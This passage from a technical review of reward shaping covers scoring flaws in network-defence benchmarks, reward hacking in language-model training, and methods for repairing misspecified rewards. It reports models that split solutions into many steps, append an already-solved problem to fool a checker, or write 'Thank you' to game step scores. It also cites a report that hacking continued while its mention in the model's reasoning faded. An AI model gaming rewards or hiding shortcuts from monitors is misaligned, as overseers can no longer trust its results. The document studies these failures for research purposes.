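| Average score | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Points charged for restores | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Share of the loss | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| Score without the charge | −109.86 | −99.23 |

The gap between the two agents shrinks from about 51 points to 11 without the charge. This calculation only removes the charge from the existing scores, and agents trained without it might behave differently. Still, it shows that most of the 51-point gap does not reflect a difference in how well the agents protect users.

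Both agents come with code that stops them from giving orders while they are busy. Rice and colleagues switched this check off in H-MARL Expert. The simulator discarded the extra orders, so the agent executed the same actions as before in all 100 episodes, but its average score fell from −136 to −282. The network had not changed, so it could not have caused the drop.

The maintainers regard discarding the orders as intended behaviour. They told a user who reported a related problem with how the program records the charge that they would probably leave the code alone, since changing it would make agents impossible to compare after the competition. Anyone who maintains a benchmark with a faulty reward has to choose between correcting it, which makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones, and leaving it alone, which means that new agents keep training on the faulty reward.

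### More accurate repairs and a worse score

The penalty can reverse the apparent ranking of two defenders. Rice and colleagues added a simple rule to KEEP that uses knowledge of which machines the attacker controls to order restores for them. When an agent has no compromised machine to look after, KEEP chooses its action as usual. They counted a restore as accurate if the attacker still held the machine just before the restore finished. With the rule, 65.2% of restores were accurate, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone, but the score was 333 points worse.

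Almost all of the difference came from discarded orders. The rule issued about 402 orders per episode, of which only about 74 took effect, so it lost 364 more points to charges than KEEP did. It scored 31 points more than KEEP on the rest of the reward. Rice and colleagues then made the rule wait until an agent was free. It carried out the same actions as before in every episode, but its score was only 5.5 points below KEEP's, with a 95% interval from 21.3 points worse to 10.1 better.

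Accuracy is not a complete measure either, because a defender could restore one machine correctly, ignore the rest and score 100%. It also depends on what counts as an accurate restore. If a restore counts whenever the agent had seen an alert about the machine since its last repair, KEEP's accuracy rises from 45.6% to 71.6%, but some of those alerts are false alarms from ordinary users and others are out of date. A published accuracy therefore needs to come with its definition and the number of restores.

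### Auditing the reward

These cases suggest a procedure for anyone who plans to use an original reward as a standard. The first step is to compare the code with the documentation, by experiment as well as by reading. Rice and colleagues ordered four restores while an agent was busy and saw the score fall by 4 points, a test that requires only one short program. Emerson and colleagues had already found faults in CAGE 2 through a similar comparison. The defender's reward was meant to depend on how many machines the attacker had exploited, but only some types of exploit reliably affected it.

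Corrections of this kind can change results. The winner of the CAGE 2 competition scored −13.76 against the better-informed attacker, but Bates and colleagues measured −15.99 after two bug fixes and retraining. An auditor should also check which program calculates the score. According to an open report on CAGE 4's issue tracker, the evaluation script uses the rewards passed to it by each submission's own code, so a submission could change its own score.

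Next, the auditor splits the score into its components. CAGE 4 has a function for this, but it stops with an error, and the standard evaluation record omits the reward for each step, so Rice and colleagues had to write their own logging program. The MiniCAGE results show how a breakdown can test an explanation. On the standard reward, the sparse positive agents averaged −137 points per episode and the standard agents −99. Bates and colleagues attributed the difference to more frequent disruptions of the key server. At 10 points each, however, the extra disruptions in their table account for only 2.5 of the 38 points. The sparse positive agents also made 19 fewer restores, which should have raised their score by 19 points. Either most of the loss came from machines that the attacker held for a long time, or the two tables describe different samples of episodes.

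The auditor also needs at least one measure that no agent was trained on, such as the number of compromised machines or the hours of work that users lost. The people who run the network should supply this measure, because they know which machines matter. Computing the within-step score requires knowing everything the attacker controls. This information is available in a simulator but not to a real defender, so Bates and colleagues recommend the score for evaluation and reward design, not for use in a live network.

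Finally, an average needs a measure of spread and some account of the worst cases. The CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes the random events in the network but not the random choices of the agent, so the same agent gets a different score each time. Across repeated runs of KEEP, the standard deviation was 59.4 points within the same network episode and 21.0 points between episodes. The agent's own random choices therefore account for

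59.4² / (59.4² + 21.0²) ≈ 89%

of the variance, with a 95% interval from 72% to nearly 100%. (This includes the different ways the attacker and the users respond to those choices.) An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, so if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's, their order could be chance. The rule for choosing actions matters even more. When KEEP always took its most probable action instead of sampling, its score fell from −187 to −552.

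Scores also vary with the training seed. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three different seeds after fixing faults in its training program, and the three agents scored −317, −219 and −190.

The mean can also hide rare disasters. On the standard MiniCAGE reward, the sparse positive agents had a worse mean per step than the standard agents (−1.37 against −0.99) but a better median (−0.97 against −1.09), so they usually did slightly better and occasionally much worse. The average of the worst 5% reveals such cases, provided the test includes difficult conditions. In Yawning Titan's largest network, the sparse positive-negative agents had a within-step score of 0.90 when the attacker always moved first, but 18.04 when the order varied and the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row. In CAGE 4, an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services made KEEP's loss about six times as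 large.

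## Shaping rewards in language-model training

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the response does. The model usually receives its original reward only once, at the end, whereas the network defenders of the last two sections could lose points at any step. Such sparse rewards are a common reason for designers to add more.

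### The original reward and the additions

The reward for a maths problem comes from a program that checks the final answer, and the reward for a programming task comes from running tests. For open-ended requests, the reward is the score of a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these rewards as compressions of what people want. For example, a check of the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

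Training on such rewards can make models exploit flawed tasks more often, even without shaping. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models tasks with exploitable flaws, such as a programming problem in which one test expects a wrong output. They compared four open models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the trained versions exploited the flaws 32% to 170% more often.

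Designers supplement the original reward with bonuses for correct formatting, good intermediate steps, tool use and partial progress, and with penalties for length. Training on a reward model usually also penalises the language model for drifting from its initial behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding steps that merely look plausible may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

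### When every attempt gets the same reward

Many current methods have the model attempt the same problem several times and compare the results. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), each attempt receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes tokens more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if they come from attempts with a negative advantage. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

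Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a software bug. The original reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and a designer considers adding 0.1 for editing a file. The table gives each reward with its advantage in brackets.

| Attempts | All fail, no bonus | All fail, with bonus | One succeeds, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that edit nothing | 0 (0) | 0 (−1) | 0 (−0.50) |
| Three that edit a file but fail | 0 (0) | 0.1 (+1) | 0.1 (−0.21) |
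| One that edits a file and fails, or succeeds in the last column | 0 (0) | 0.1 (+1) | 1.1 (+2.62) |

The bonus restores a learning signal when all eight attempts fail, but that signal only reflects whether an attempt made an edit. The size of the bonus hardly matters in this case because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.001 or 10 would also give advantages of −1 and +1. The bonus weight λ makes a difference only when at least one attempt succeeds, and editing without fixing the bug then has a negative advantage.

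If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a group of eight contains no success 66% of the time. The share of such groups is higher in practice because successes cluster on the easier problems. On a hard set of tasks, a small bonus can therefore determine what the model learns from most groups. Some methods subtract the mean of the other attempts without dividing by the standard deviation. Under these methods, the advantages in the middle column would be about ±0.06, and a smaller bonus would have a smaller effect.

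### Partial credit for looking busy

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to repair real bugs in complete software projects, using about 280 problems from the SWE-bench collection. In the first run, the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, and almost every attempt failed. Within about 30 training steps, its choices became nearly deterministic and its responses shrank to around four tokens.

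Verma then changed the training over five more runs. The fourth run gave partial credit based on the length of the response, the commands run, their output and the changes made to the code. Groups no longer consisted entirely of zero rewards, and the reward signal was stable for the first time. The sixth run reached step 146 without collapsing, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model fixed essentially no more bugs than it had at the start. The mean reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146.

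Verma thinks the partial credit gave the model something to learn, but that it learned to be active rather than to make repairs. The second claim is less certain than the first, because the shaped reward should have risen if the model was getting better at collecting activity bonuses, and it fell slightly. Any such learning probably happened before step 16. Verma also blames the size of the model, the small number of problems, and the use of a single reward for about ten rounds of commands. No run isolates the effect of partial credit, because the fourth run also changed how the training averages over tokens, and the sixth changed five settings.

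Giving credit for activity is risky at such low success rates. Suppose a repair earns a reward of 1 and activity earns up to 0.2. A policy that repairs 10% of bugs and collects no activity credit averages 0.10, while one that repairs 5% and always collects the full credit averages 0.25. Keeping the credit well below 1 ensures that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, but the policy that repairs fewer bugs can still have the higher average.

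Extra rewards helped in another of Verma's projects, a smaller model that searches for information before it answers. Training collapsed when the model was rewarded only for accurate answers, but not when it was rewarded for several things. Without rewards for its behaviour, the model also made far too many tool calls.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

A *process reward model* gives more informative partial credit by judging each step of a solution. The way a designer combines these judgements affects how many steps the trained model writes. If good steps have positive scores and the scores are added, an extra good step raises the total. If each score is instead the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, as in one formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, every uncertain step lowers the total. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct total −0.51, and five total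 −0.26.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that models exploit both directions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 maths problems with groups of 16 attempts. A separate checker marked each step as correct or incorrect and gave a final verdict of 0 or 1. One version of the reward was

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict)

A failed solution with three correct steps out of four scores 0.30. If the model splits the same correct work into 19 steps, the share of correct steps rises to 19 out of 20 and the score to 0.38. The trained model broke simple operations into many small steps. Its training reward rose steadily, but of the four ways of using the checker that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one produced the lowest accuracy on test problems. In another version, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the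 model put its whole solution into a single step to get a perfect step score of 1.

The final verdict could also be exploited. The model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the checker judged that problem instead. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues fixed this with a format rule that allows one answer and no text after it. They multiplied the verdict by 1 if the response followed the rule and by 0 if it did not, so a model can't earn any reward from good formatting alone.

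With the format rule and the final verdict, the checker worked better than the original reward. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 34.5% before reinforcement learning, 43.9% after training on checked answers and 47.4% after training on the checker's verdicts. The advantage was small on some benchmarks, including two sets of 30 competition problems where it was one problem each. A random reward produced no improvement, so the gain did not come from extra training alone.

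A checker's test score does not reliably predict how well it works as a reward. Rahman and colleagues also trained a checker that did not explain its judgements. It was slightly better at finding errors than the one that did (67.5 against 65.7 on a standard test), but the model trained on its verdicts reached only 44.1%.

### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main fault is adding up the scores of a solution's steps. Suppose a solution has three general planning steps, each with a score of 0.8, and a wrong calculation with a score of −0.5. The sum is 1.9, and another planning step with the same score raises it to 2.7. In the paper's experiments, models trained on such sums learned to plan without solving the problem.

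They replaced the sum with the lowest score, which is −0.5 in this example no matter how many planning steps the model adds. To do this within an ordinary training program, they multiplied each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where the weights add up to 1. With T = 0.1, almost all the weight is on the step with the lowest score.

The table gives the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on five maths benchmarks. The last three rows use the best copy saved during training.

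| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, at step 80 | About 30% |
| Checked answers | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training on step scores also reached the same accuracy as training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. The combined reward's lead is less certain than it looks because it comes almost entirely from one benchmark of 40 problems. Without that benchmark, the last three averages are all between 45% and 46%. However, the combination also came first with two other starting models.

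Taking the lowest step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. From training step 270, the reward from step scores rose while the share of correct answers, which the researchers logged but did not use for training, fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the checker, which reads from left to right and cannot detect that no solution will follow. Taking the minimum may have contributed, because adding a solution step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Including some checked answers in training prevented this failure.

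Checking answers does not prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in the combined reward, the run collapsed at training step 365. Shortly before the collapse, the answer checker had begun marking long, highly repetitive responses as correct.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes similar behaviour, with models producing nonsensical text and unnecessary steps. The researchers reduced this by clipping the step rewards and bounding their total. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also cites several reports of models that add correct but needless steps, or use very few steps, without answering more accurately.

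A crude reward for reasoning steps does not always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a bonus of 3 for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 school maths problems, the trained model wrote an average of 6.1 lines. Its correct responses had more lines than its incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). The paper concludes that the model was not simply adding empty lines, but does not rule out subtler ways of exploiting the reward.

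The threshold may explain why this bonus did little harm. About nine in ten responses had at least three lines, and further lines added no reward. In a method that compares attempts within a group, a bonus that every attempt receives cancels out.

### Bounding a learned reward

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it learned from. Training can push a language model towards unusual responses with very high scores, where the scores say little about quality. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, therefore replace the score r with

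1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response, written by the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The formula is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 4 points more gets 0.98, and one that scores 8 points more gets 0.9997, so the second 4 points add only about 0.02. Fu and colleagues call this reward shaping, although it transforms the reward instead of adding a bonus.

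The sigmoid keeps the order of any two responses to the same prompt, but it can change how policies rank by average reward. Suppose one policy always scores 2 points above the reference, while another scores 10 above half the time and 2 below the other half. The second has the higher average score, 4 against 2, but after the transformation it averages 0.56 and the first averages 0.88. The transformed reward therefore favours consistent small improvements over occasional very high scores.

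Fu and colleagues tested several methods on a 2-billion-parameter model. The win rate in the table is how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, adjusted for response length.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
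| Score with the effect of length removed (ODIN) | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

When the score was left unchanged, the learned reward kept rising during training while the win rate fell. Clipping also sets an upper limit, but that limit can rise with the average score, which may be why clipping did not help.

The contrast between 0.1% and 70.8% exaggerates the benefit of the sigmoid, because all the win rates are from the end of one pass through the training data, when the model trained on the unchanged score had already got much worse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little for the best copy saved during training. It mainly keeps the model good for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less. The main comparison also used a weak penalty (a weight of 0.005) for drifting from the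 starting model. In a separate test, raising that weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward and improved the win rate, even without the sigmoid.

The benefit also depends on the model and the training method. The sigmoid prevented a collapse in three of four starting models, while the fourth improved steadily with or without it. The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO. Two of the researchers also did a small check of the automatic judgements. They preferred the sigmoid-trained model's responses in 70.0% and 71.5% of 200 comparisons, close to the language-model judge's 68.5%.

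### Length and other penalties

ODIN trains a reward model with separate scores for length and quality, then uses only the quality score to train the language model. Yet that language model produced the longest responses in the table. Removing the link between length and quality in existing responses evidently did not stop it from producing much longer ones that scored well.

A direct length penalty lowers the reward for longer reasoning. If each token subtracts 0.0001 and a correct answer earns 1, another 1,000 tokens of working subtract 0.1, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On a hard problem, the person who asked might still value a smaller improvement.

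GRPO can give even a tiny length penalty a large effect. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, and four use 400 tokens while four use 800, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whatever the size of the penalty. The same happens if all eight are wrong, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers to problems it can't yet solve.

Training pressure on a model's written reasoning may hide shortcuts without preventing them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run where mentions of hacking in the reasoning became less common while signs of hacking in the solutions increased.

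### How far potential-based shaping carries over

Potential-based shaping adds the same total to every policy's return, provided the potential is zero at the end of each episode. This result applies to text generation, where every response ends, even without a discount (γ = 1). Cheng and colleagues used γ = 1, while Fu and colleagues used 0.999, which reduces a reward 1,000 tokens away to 37% of its full value.

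A natural potential is a checker's estimate of the chance that the model will reach the correct answer from the text so far. With γ = 1, the shaping reward for a step is the change in this estimate. A needless step that leaves the estimate unchanged gets zero reward, so splitting a solution into more steps does not increase the total reward. The table shows two failed attempts at the same problem.

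| Attempt | Potential at the start, after step 1, after step 2, at the end | Shaping rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0 | +0.4, −0.1, −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Poor | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | −0.1, 0, −0.1 | −0.2 |

The totals are equal, as the theorem requires. This makes the shaping safe, but it also prevents the shaping from solving the problem the designer added it for. If GRPO scores each attempt by its total reward, eight failed attempts still have equal scores, so the model still learns nothing from them.

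Even when a method credits each token only with the rewards that come after it, the remaining shaping rewards from any point in a response add up to minus the current potential, whichever continuation the model chooses. They can make training less noisy but do not favour one continuation over another. Potential-based shaping can provide early guidance if the method looks only a few steps ahead and estimates the rewards beyond that. The potential then acts as an initial estimate of future reward, as in Wiewiora's result for Q-learning.

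A designer could break the tie by leaving the potential at the checker's last estimate when the response ends. The promising attempt would then have a total of 0.3 and the poor one −0.1. But this amounts to adding a learned reward for the final text, which a model could raise by finding texts that the checker overrates, as happened with "Thank you" in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The same applies to responses that the program cuts off at a maximum length, because the cutoff also ends the episode.

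A model trained by comparing the total rewards of its attempts can learn from a group of failures only if the designer scores some failures higher than others. No theorem can guarantee that this scoring is safe for every task. In software repair, rewarding each previously failing test that now passes is at least closer to the goal than rewarding each command run.

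## Repairing a misspecified reward

How to repair a reward depends on what is wrong with it. Added bonuses may distort a sound original reward, the reward may leave out a goal or give it too little weight, or the designer may not know what the reward should be. A remedy for one fault can worsen another. For example, an algorithm that cancels harmful bonuses will also cancel a bonus for a goal that the original reward leaves out.

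### Removing, rewriting or fading a bonus

If a bonus meant only to speed up learning lowers the original return, the simplest repair is to remove it. The agent then trains on the undistorted original reward but loses the bonus's guidance. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, compared training methods on 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully designed shaping rewards. Agents trained only on the task reward generally did worse than those trained only on the shaping rewards. In network defence, however, a plain reward for a clean network sometimes worked better than a detailed list of penalties.

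Rewriting the bonus as a potential keeps some guidance and leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent may not learn any faster. In the robot tasks, potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. This was a weak test, though, because Lee and colleagues used each task's existing shaping reward as the potential. A good potential estimates a state's long-run value, which a reward written for single steps may estimate poorly.

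A designer can also give a bonus only once instead of repeatedly. This removes the agent's reason to prolong an episode, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that a single bonus can still change which path is best.

*Fading* keeps the bonus early in training and gradually reduces its weight to zero. By the end, the agent trains on the original reward, but it may already have learned a bad habit. In Klassen's undiscounted example, the reward favours shuttling back and forth whenever the bonus weight is above two thirds. If the weight falls steadily from 1 to 0, this is the first third of training. The agent can recover later only if it still explores enough to find the goal.

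Fading a potential-based reward has a further complication. Suppose a state has a potential of 100, and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while the agent is there. Ignoring the discount, the agent gains 50 on entering and loses only 40 on leaving, so it keeps 10 for having been in a high-potential state. Bahrpeyma explains that the weight w has to go inside the potential:

F = γw_{t+1}Φ(s′) − w_tΦ(s)

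The 50 gained on entering then becomes 40, and the terms cancel again. Changing the weight only between episodes also works, because the potential then stays fixed within each episode.

### Letting an algorithm set the weight

*Bilevel* methods choose the bonus weight by its effect on the original return. An inner loop trains the policy on the shaped reward, and an outer loop adjusts the weight. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the weight vary with the state and action. After each round of training, their method estimates how a small change in the weights would have changed the policy, and through it the original return. It then moves the weights in the direction that raises that return.

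They tested the bilevel method on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, with a shaping reward that penalised the agent for reducing the pole's lean. Agents that received this penalty at a fixed weight did badly throughout training. With continuous actions, two versions of the method reached about 180 steps and a third about 130. The learned weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus. However, an agent without shaping also reached about 180 steps, so removing the penalty would have worked as well.

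Learning was faster with a single adjustable weight than with the full method when the shaping was entirely good or entirely bad, but the full method did better when the shaping was good on one side of the pole and bad on the other.

The outer loop evaluates the shaping reward only by the original return. In another test, Hu and colleagues gave a hopping robot a shaping reward for using little motor torque. Two versions of their method first reduced the torque and then raised it again, because hopping well required more. This was a success by their standard, but if the designer had added this reward to protect the motors, the algorithm would have removed that protection.

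Bilevel methods need more computation than ordinary training, and their estimates of the original return are noisy. They have little information for improving the shaping reward if the agent never earns any of the original reward. The outer loop can also choose a shaping reward that works only in the training environments. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a separate validation score to choose the shaping reward.

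### A constraint on the original return

Lee and colleagues' method, *Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization* (HEPO), keeps the shaping reward but requires the agent to match a reference agent on the original reward. The reference agent trains on the shaping reward alone. HEPO repeats four steps:

1. Each agent collects half of the new training data.
2. The reference agent learns from all the data, using only the shaping reward h.
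3. The main agent learns from the same data, using (1 + α)r + h, where r is the original reward and α starts at some value of zero or more.
4. The program compares the two agents' original returns and updates α:

α ← max(0, α − η × (main agent's return − reference agent's return))

The number η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 0.5, η is 0.01, and the main agent's original return is 80 while the reference agent's is 100. Then α rises to 0.7, and the weight on the original reward rises from 1.5 to 1.7. When the main agent is ahead, α falls and the shaping reward has more influence.

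On the 29 robot tasks, a HEPO agent had a 62% chance of beating an agent trained on the shaping reward alone. A fixed mixture of the two rewards did slightly worse than the shaping reward alone. Lee and colleagues also asked 12 graduate students to write shaping rewards quickly for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. HEPO scored 0.94 on average and training on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44, where 1 is the performance with the benchmark's expert-designed reward. Two students had given the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

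Part of this gain may come from using the original reward, which the agents scoring 0.44 never received, and part from adjusting α. The reported averages for the students' rewards do not include a fixed mixture, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from each.

HEPO's guarantee is weak when its reference agent performs poorly. In Klassen's bicycle example, the reference agent is trained on bonuses alone and learns to shuttle. Over 300 steps, shuttling has an original return of −300 and collects 450 in bonuses. The direct ride has an original return of 97 and collects 9 in bonuses. Once the main agent rides directly, its original return is far above the reference agent's, so α falls. When α is below about 0.11, shuttling scores higher than the direct ride on the main agent's reward. If the main agent switches to shuttling, its original return equals the reference agent's, so α stops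 changing and shuttling continues to score higher.

An earlier method, *Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization* (EIPO), compares the main agent with a reference agent trained on the original reward alone. In the bicycle example, the reference agent's return would be 97, so shuttling would violate the constraint. EIPO is the better choice when the designer wants to rule out any loss from shaping. But if the original reward is too sparse to learn from, the reference agent will perform poorly and be easy to match. In the robot tasks, EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone but no better than training on the shaping reward alone.

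Both methods train two policies, which takes a lot of memory for a large language model. Lee and colleagues also point out that HEPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

### What an adaptive method has to beat

Bahrpeyma classifies methods that change their guidance during training by what researchers have proved about them. Methods in the first and strongest class preserve the best policy exactly. Those in the second, including some fading methods, recover it in the limit, and those in the third have some weaker formal result. Methods in the fourth, such as that of Hu and colleagues, check the original return but have no such proof, and those in the fifth have neither a proof nor a check. None of the 21 adaptive shaping methods he counts both chooses its shaping by measured performance and preserves the best policy exactly. Nothing rules out this combination. For instance, an outer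 loop could adjust only a potential, so that even a bad adjustment would leave the best policy unchanged.

Bahrpeyma asks for three comparisons: shaped training with unshaped training, adaptive shaping with fixed shaping, and the return the agent trains on with the original return or another outside standard. Without the comparison to fixed shaping, a designer can't tell whether the adaptation helped or the bonus was already good. The fixed version should be well tuned, because the adaptive method's only benefit may be to save the designer a search over a few weights.

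He also recommends testing with deliberately wrong guidance and with the updates switched off partway through training. A method can preserve the best policy and still make learning unstable, and guidance that was accurate for early behaviour can become wrong as the agent reaches new situations.

### When a goal is missing or counts too little

If the original reward omits a goal, a change that preserves its best policy won't correct the fault, so the designer has to change the objective. If there is an agreed limit, such as the taxi permit's average saving of 3 units of energy per trip, the designer can impose it as a constraint instead of guessing a weight.

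A *Lagrange multiplier* turns the limit into a penalty that adjusts itself. The taxi's score is minus the trip time, minus λ for each unit by which the saving falls short of 3. After each round of training, the program updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.1 × (3 − units saved))

The penalty grows while the taxi saves less than the limit requires and shrinks when it saves more. HEPO adjusts α the same way, with the reference agent's return as the limit. The table starts at λ = 0.5 and assumes that each round finds the best policy for the current λ. Policy A takes 10 minutes and saves 1 unit, and policy B takes 14 minutes and saves 5.

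| Round | λ | Best policy | Units saved | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | A | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | A | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | B | 5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | A | 1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | B | 5 | 0.9 |

The multiplier gets close to λ = 1 without anyone choosing a weight, then moves back and forth across it. From round 3 on, the taxi alternates between A and B, averaging 12 minutes and 3 units, the same as the coin toss that meets the limit exactly. But if the company stops training after round 5 and keeps the latest policy, it gets A, which breaks the limit. The designer therefore has to test the saved policy against the limit or keep a mixture of policies. Real training changes a policy more gradually but can also oscillate.

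An impossible limit causes a different failure. If the company required 6 units, even B would fall short, so λ would rise forever and trip time would hardly matter. A multiplier that keeps growing suggests that the limit is impossible or that the agent has not learned to meet it. The agent may also break the limit many times during training, which matters if it trains on a real road.

A designer can also limit how much of the original return is lost. In the network-defence case, the designer could train the agent to protect the payroll servers as well as possible while keeping that loss within the 300-point cap.

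*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) treats safety requirements as constraints and shapes the reward with a potential that guides the agent towards its target and comfortable behaviour. Each requirement has a score from 0 to 1, which the method multiplies by the scores of all the more important requirements. The potential is the sum of these products. If reaching the target ranks above comfort, and their scores are 0.5 and 0.8, the potential is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Comfort therefore adds little until the agent gets near the target. The shaping doesn't change the best policy under the constraints.

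A constraint covers only what it measures. Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a fault in the rest of the reward.

### The cleaning robot

Osei applied a penalty of this kind to the robot that hid dirt under rugs. The repaired reward subtracts 1 for each piece the robot covers, and another 1 if it is still carrying a piece when the episode ends. The table shows what each piece of dirt contributes, leaving out discounting and a potential-based bonus that guides the robot to the dirt and the bin.

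| What happens to the dirt | Sensor reward | True reward | Cost | Sensor reward − 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Still carried at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the sensor reward equals the true reward plus the cost, as in the training log. The robot trained on the last column. Osei describes the penalty as Lagrangian, but its weight stayed at 2, so it was a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty is enough here because each exploit gains exactly 1, and any weight above 1 makes it a loss. With a weight of exactly 1, the penalized reward would equal the true reward. Osei stresses that the agent never received the true reward in training, but the sensor reward and the cost together contain the same information.

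The repaired robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, whereas the original had delivered none. The sensor read 23 in both cases, so its reading alone would not have shown the improvement. The repaired robot still had a cost of 1 without covering anything, so it ended the episode carrying a piece. This contradicts Osei's statement that the final policy did not abandon pieces in this way.

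The penalty may not explain the whole gain. The repaired robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the unrepaired one. The demonstrations therefore seem essential. To separate the effects, Osei would have to train one robot with only the demonstrations and another with only the penalty, both for 800 episodes. The experiment also used only one room layout.

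A hard limit on the cost would give a stronger guarantee. If the program stops the robot from running up a cost above K, the identity means that

true reward ≥ sensor reward − K

For example, with a limit of 1 and a sensor gain of 3, the robot must have delivered at least two pieces. Osei did not test this version. The guarantee also depends on the designer knowing every exploit. If the robot learned to block the sensor's view, the sensor reward would rise while the true reward and the cost stayed the same. The identity would then fail, and someone would have to count the dirt in the bin to notice.

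### When the designer is unsure what to reward

A designer can't write a penalty for a problem that nobody has thought of. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross terrain with dirt paths and grass. She wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and may drive through it if it takes the reward literally.

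The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. It considers a set of possible true rewards and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V) / Z

V is the value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, measured under that possible true reward. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. β measures how reliable the designer is, and at β = 0 the written reward provides no evidence about the true one.

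Suppose, for example, that every step has a reward of −1. In training, the robot can take four steps on dirt or two on grass. Alice could write a reward that penalises grass, which leads to the dirt route, or one that doesn't, which leads to the grass route. She writes the one with the penalty. The true reward may subtract an extra 3 or nothing for each grass square, and an extra 10 or nothing for each lava square. The robot initially assigns equal probability to all four combinations, and β is 1.

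| Possible true reward | Chance that Alice writes the grass penalty | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 3, lava costs 10 | 98% | 45% |
| Grass costs 3, lava costs nothing | 98% | 45% |
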